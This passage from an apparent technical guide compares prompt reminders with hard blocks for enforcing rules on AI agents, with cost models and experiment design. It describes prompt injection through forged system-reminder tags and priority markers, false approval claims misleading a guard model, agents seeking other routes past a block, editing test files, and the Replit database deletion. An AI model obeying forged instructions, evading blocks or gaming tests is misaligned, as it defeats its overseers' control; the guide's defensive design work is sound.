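$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{label})}{P(\text{forged}\mid\text{label})}=\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{forged})}\times\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{forged})}$$

Suppose one in ten command-like messages near tool results is genuine, which gives odds of 1 to 9. If every genuine message has the label and every attacker copies it, the label leaves those odds unchanged. If the harness removes 99% of the copies, a genuine message is 100 times as likely as a forged one to have the label. The odds that a labelled message is genuine are then 100 to 9, or about a 92% chance. Training can't teach a model to rely on a label that carries no information, even though the model doesn't do this calculation explicitly.

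If a hook's text already contains the tag that marks system reminders, Claude Code alters the tag so that it no longer works. This matters when the hook passes on text that strangers can write, such as a list of open issues. Files and web pages that the agent opens itself can also contain forged tags, so a harness needs to protect against forged tags there as well.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes marking each instruction's authority separately from its message role. A numbered marker surrounds each instruction, and the system prompt explains which number takes priority when instructions conflict. A harness could then put a high-priority reminder and low-priority web text in the same message without giving them equal authority. But if the markers are ordinary text, an attacker could write one with the highest priority, so the harness would still have to remove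 forged markers.

Even a genuine reminder can be wrong. When a user resumes a Claude Code session, the harness replays most of the text that hooks inserted earlier instead of running those hooks again, so a message about the current state of the code may be out of date. Session-start hooks do run again, which makes them a better place for facts that change.

A hard block works whatever the model believes. If the harness refuses every push to the main branch, a false claim on a web page that the user approved one won't change the result. But the explanation that comes with the block is still text, so an agent that distrusts it may keep looking for another way to push. And if the block depends on a guard model that reads the same web page, the false claim could mislead the guard too. Customers' lies about a supervisor's approval occasionally seemed to mislead PolicyGuard in this way.

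## Deciding which rules to state and which to enforce

A developer with 20 rules for an agent could write them all in its prompt, or enforce as many as possible by blocking actions that break them. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, argues that a rule precise enough for a hard mechanism to enforce should be enforced by one. Some developers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which maintains the Strands toolkit, argue instead that a bare refusal often halts useful work, while a correction lets the agent finish.

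### The case for enforcement

Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, considers how precise each rule is and whether the mechanism enforcing it can guarantee the result. Ordinary code can enforce a precise rule such as "Never output a word on this list." "Prevent hateful speech" is vague, so a model has to judge each case and will sometimes be wrong. Baracaldo accepts these errors because nothing better exists for vague rules.

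She objects to "Pretty Please" enforcement, her term for relying on a prompt when a hard mechanism is available. A prompt can still usefully guide an agent's plans, as long as nobody counts it as enforcement.

Her main example is the Replit incident. She argues that access control would have prevented it, but that depends on the kind. A rule against delete commands would have let through the test command that deleted the records in the rebuilt version. An account without write access to the live database would have prevented the deletion, whatever command the agent ran.

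Rules can also conflict. Baracaldo gives the example of a ban on sending email that stops an agent from alerting a user's emergency contact. Hospitals handle similar conflicts with "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open a chart without the usual permission. A model might recognize such an exception by itself, but whoever writes a hard block has to foresee it.

### The case for correction

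In *Runtime Guardrails for AI Agents*, Fuentes demonstrates the AWS approach with an agent that books hotels. A user asks to book for 15 guests at a hotel that takes at most 10. In one version, a hook cancels the call and returns a message that 15 guests exceeds the maximum. The agent asks the user whether to change the number and waits for an answer. In the other version, a check instructs the agent to reduce the number to 10, retry, and inform the user, and the agent does so. The first version took about 4 seconds and the second about 6, but only the second ended with a booking.

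The second result isn't obviously better. The user wanted space for 15 people, and five of them now have nowhere to sleep. Asking first was arguably the right response, since only the user knows whether to split the group or try another hotel.

The demo also doesn't cleanly compare blocking with correction. The hook already gave a reason, and its developer could have added the same instruction to reduce the number and retry. The second check was less reliable because it searched the model's text for a number followed by "guest" instead of reading the number in the call. It would miss "fifteen guests" and, because of a fault in the search pattern, "100 guests".

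### Where the two sides agree

Fuentes keeps hard blocks for rules with no acceptable workaround, such as taking payment before confirming a booking and complying with card security standards. She recommends correction for rules such as booking limits and date formats, and describes the two methods as complementary. Strands Agents' *Lesson 7* likewise uses code to make sure an agent looks up the customer and their order history before it issues a refund, "rather than hoping the prompt gets followed".

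Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different uses of the word "steering". In Strands, guiding an agent before a tool call cancels the call and tells the agent why. In Oracle's framework, an action called GUIDE lets the call through with a note, and a separate action called INTERRUPT blocks it. A developer who switched on GUIDE after reading about Strands' results would therefore not be blocking any calls.

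Both sides would therefore enforce precise, high-stakes rules and only state vague, low-stakes ones in the instructions. They differ mainly on rules that are precise but not very important, where the right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Comparing the costs

The expected cost of a method is the number of violations it lets through times the cost of each, plus the number of permitted calls it refuses times the cost of each:

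$$\text{expected cost}=V\,c_V+F\,c_F$$

Take an invented case of 1,000 runs, each with one permitted call that a block might refuse. A reminder leaves 20 violations and refuses nothing. A block leaves one violation but refuses 30 permitted calls, and each refusal costs somebody five minutes. If a violation costs c minutes, the totals are

$$\text{reminder}=20c \qquad\qquad \text{block}=c+30\times 5=c+150$$

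The block is cheaper when 19c is more than 150, so when a violation costs more than about 7.9 minutes.

| Rule | Cost of one violation | Total with a reminder | Total with a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a style guide | 1 minute to fix | 20 minutes | 151 minutes |
| Don't delete the database | 8 hours to restore a backup | 160 hours | 10.5 hours |

The threshold depends heavily on how many permitted calls the block examines. If each run contained 100 such calls and the block still refused 3% of them, it would refuse 3,000 calls, and the threshold would rise to about 13 hours. At auto mode's reported refusal rate of 0.4%, the threshold would be under two hours. A developer can therefore lower the threshold considerably by writing a block that rarely applies to harmless calls.

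Correction reduces the time lost to each refusal. If the agent found another permitted way to do the task in 30 seconds, without involving anyone, the threshold in the original case would fall from 7.9 minutes to about 47 seconds. But correction helps most when the agent was wrong. If the guard mistakenly blocks a permitted call, its advice may also be wrong, and the agent may never get the call through, as often happened in *TACT-Bench*.

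### What an average hides

In the database example, the block leads to far smaller expected losses than the reminder but is still not good enough. Even with the block, one deletion is expected in 1,000 runs, which means about a 63% chance of at least one if the runs are independent. A deletion would lose a day's work if there is a backup, but could ruin the company if there isn't.

Expected cost doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. Losing $100 in each of 10,000 runs costs the same on average as a 1 in 10,000 chance per run of losing $1 million. A small business might absorb the small losses over several years but not survive the large one. Rare disasters also tend not to appear in tests. By the rule of three, 600 runs without a deletion are still compatible with a rate of one deletion in every 200 runs, but a developer who used the observed rate would estimate the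 cost as zero.

For this reason, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* argues that developers need to be able to rule out actions in high-stakes work, even if the agent usually behaves well. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of airline tasks with a violation from 52% to 20%, which is a large improvement but doesn't rule out any action. In the database example, the developer could rule out direct deletion by giving the agent a read-only account.

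### Which rules suit which method

Developers can rarely estimate all these drawbacks well, but some properties of the rule itself can help them decide, starting with whether anyone can undo a violation.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An agent can often undo an edit to a private file, but it can't undo a password leak by deleting the message. Restoring a file can also erase changes that somebody else has made since the copy was saved, as happened in the paper's experiments.

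Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to refuse a call, because people often want irreversible things done. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that refuses any change unless it can find a good enough way to reverse it. On τ²-bench, the average score rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks but fell from 0.213 to 0.113 on retail tasks. The stronger Qwen3.5-27B got worse in all three domains. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the guard prevented.

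Asking a person about every such call has a drawback too, since it interrupts them often. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs, their guard would have required approval 1,904 times. A rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have required it 1,895 times, so the guard's finer categories didn't reduce the interruptions.

Whether code can check a rule depends largely on the agent's tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found that code could enforce 93 of 126 rules for three specialized agents. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The 33 rules that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. Code could enforce a far smaller share of the rules in CLAUDE.md files, probably because coding agents have much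 broader tools.

A developer can sometimes replace a vague rule with a cruder one that code can check. For example, an airline might forbid its agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Code can block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but then a customer who asks for "something for the delay" gets nothing.

Language models can also translate written rules into code. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl and Maisel (2026) had a model draft formal policies and revise them in response to criticism. These policies covered substantially more of a medical agent's written rules than earlier hand-coded policies did. But a formally valid policy can still misstate the rule it came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the text and the code should agree on every decision, but that nobody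 can check this directly because the text is ambiguous.

If a rule requires an action, a block can at most keep the agent from finishing until it has taken that action. Baracaldo describes another option from traditional access control, in which a decision to grant access can come with an obligation that the enforcing software carries out. A harness could similarly run the tests or send a confirmation itself, although it couldn't write good tests.

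The last consideration is whether someone might try to break the rule. If a reminder fails on 2% of independent attempts, an attacker who can try 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A fixed check gives the same answer every time, but an attacker who finds a gap in it can use that gap every time. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, GPT-5 broke an enforceable rule in 23% of ordinary medical tasks and in 62% of tasks where the simulated user tried to make it break one.

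| Rule | Can anyone undo a violation? | Can code check it? | Forbids or requires? | Might someone try to break it? | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use one date format | Yes | Yes | Requires | No | Have software correct the format |
| Keep a friendly tone | Partly | No | Requires | Rarely | State it, and add a model check if it matters |
| Don't edit test files | Yes, with version control | Direct edits only | Forbids | The agent, if the tests are hard to pass | Explained block, plus a review of the changes |
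| Run the tests before finishing | Yes | Yes | Requires | The agent, if it is short of time | Refuse to finish, or have the harness run them |
| Don't refund without looking up the order | Partly | Yes | Forbids | Customers | Explained block |
| Don't offer compensation unless asked | Partly | Only a cruder version | Forbids | Customers | State it, add a guard model, and cap the amount |
| Don't send customer data to outsiders | No | Recipients, but only some content | Forbids | Attackers | Allow only listed recipients |
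| Don't delete the live database | Only with a backup | Yes, through database permissions | Forbids | Attackers, though accidents also happen | Remove write access and keep backups |

A rule that the harness enforces can also stay in the prompt. Removing it shortens the prompt, which may help the agent follow the remaining rules, but the agent then learns about the rule only when the harness blocks a call. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* raises this tradeoff but doesn't test it.

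### Testing the methods on your own agent

Because results vary so much between models and tasks, a developer may need to run a test. Four conditions are enough to separate the effect of the text from the effect of blocking the action: no intervention, a reminder, a block without an explanation, and a block with an explanation.

All four conditions should use the same model, system prompt, tools and limits. They should run on a copy of the real environment with invented data, since two of them let violations happen. Some tasks should give the agent a reason to break the rule. Others should require permitted calls that resemble violations, so that the test can detect overblocking.

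The same check should run in every condition. Where it doesn't block, it should record what it would have blocked, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* did for its unguarded agents. The reminder and the explained block should use the same wording, but the reminder has to arrive before the call to prevent a violation, for instance when the agent first opens a test file. Advisory interception would be a useful fifth condition because its message arrives at the same moment as the explained block's.

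The developer then runs every task several times in each condition, in random order. If the test uses real work instead, the harness can randomly assign each session to a condition.

Suppose agents complete 70% of tasks with no intervention, 74% with the reminder, 66% with the silent block and 76% with the explained block. The text then raises completion by 4 percentage points when the call goes through and by 10 when the harness stops it. Stopping the call lowers completion by 4 points without an explanation and raises it by 2 with one. A developer who tested only no intervention and the explained block would see a gain of 6 points and not know that the block alone lowers completion.

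Small tests can't reliably measure differences like these. A developer would need roughly 850 independent runs per condition to reliably detect a rise from 70% to 76%. With 100 runs per condition, they could reliably detect only a drop of about 19 points or more.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested two interventions, each triggered by a model's prediction of failure rather than by a rule. The harness either added a warning after the action or undid the action and let the agent try again. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, undoing actions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to about 38%, even though the predictor was quite accurate.

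They also removed the message while keeping the rest of the intervention. When the harness undid actions, the message raised success by only one point for Qwen-3-8B and two for GLM-4.7, which could easily be chance. Interrupting the agent seemed to matter more than the message. With Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% when the predictor chose when to intervene, and 49% when interventions were equally frequent but came at random steps.

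Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without the intervention. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without it, r the share of those failures that it turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta=p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

so the intervention helps only if

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. The full test also showed gains, but smaller ones, of between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

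The estimates of r and d also include chance variation. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, an intervention that does nothing will appear to rescue half of the failures and ruin half of the successes. Running the tasks twice without the intervention would show how often results change by chance.

### Why runs with a reminder look worse

Comparing past runs in which a reminder fired with runs in which it didn't is a misleading substitute for the experiment, because most reminders fire when something has gone wrong.

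Suppose a reminder fires in 200 of 1,000 runs, when the agent has ignored a failing test. Those runs succeed 50% of the time, but would have succeeded only 40% of the time without the reminder, so it leads to 20 more successes. The other 800 runs succeed 90% of the time. Comparing the success rates of the two groups would therefore make the reminder seem very harmful, even though it helped.

The bias can also make a reminder seem more effective than it is. A reminder that fires when the agent tries to finish never reaches runs that crash or run out of time, so the runs that receive it will look better even if the agent ignores it.

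Random assignment removes both biases, provided that the developer compares all the runs in each condition. In the first example, that would show 82% with reminders and 80% without. The difference is small because most runs never trigger the reminder. A more efficient method is for the harness to run the detector in every run and choose at random, when it first fires, whether to send the reminder. Comparing only the runs in which the detector fired would then show the full effect, 50% against 40%. The harness should apply the same choice for the rest of the run, because a reminder changes what the agent does next and therefore whether the detector fires again.
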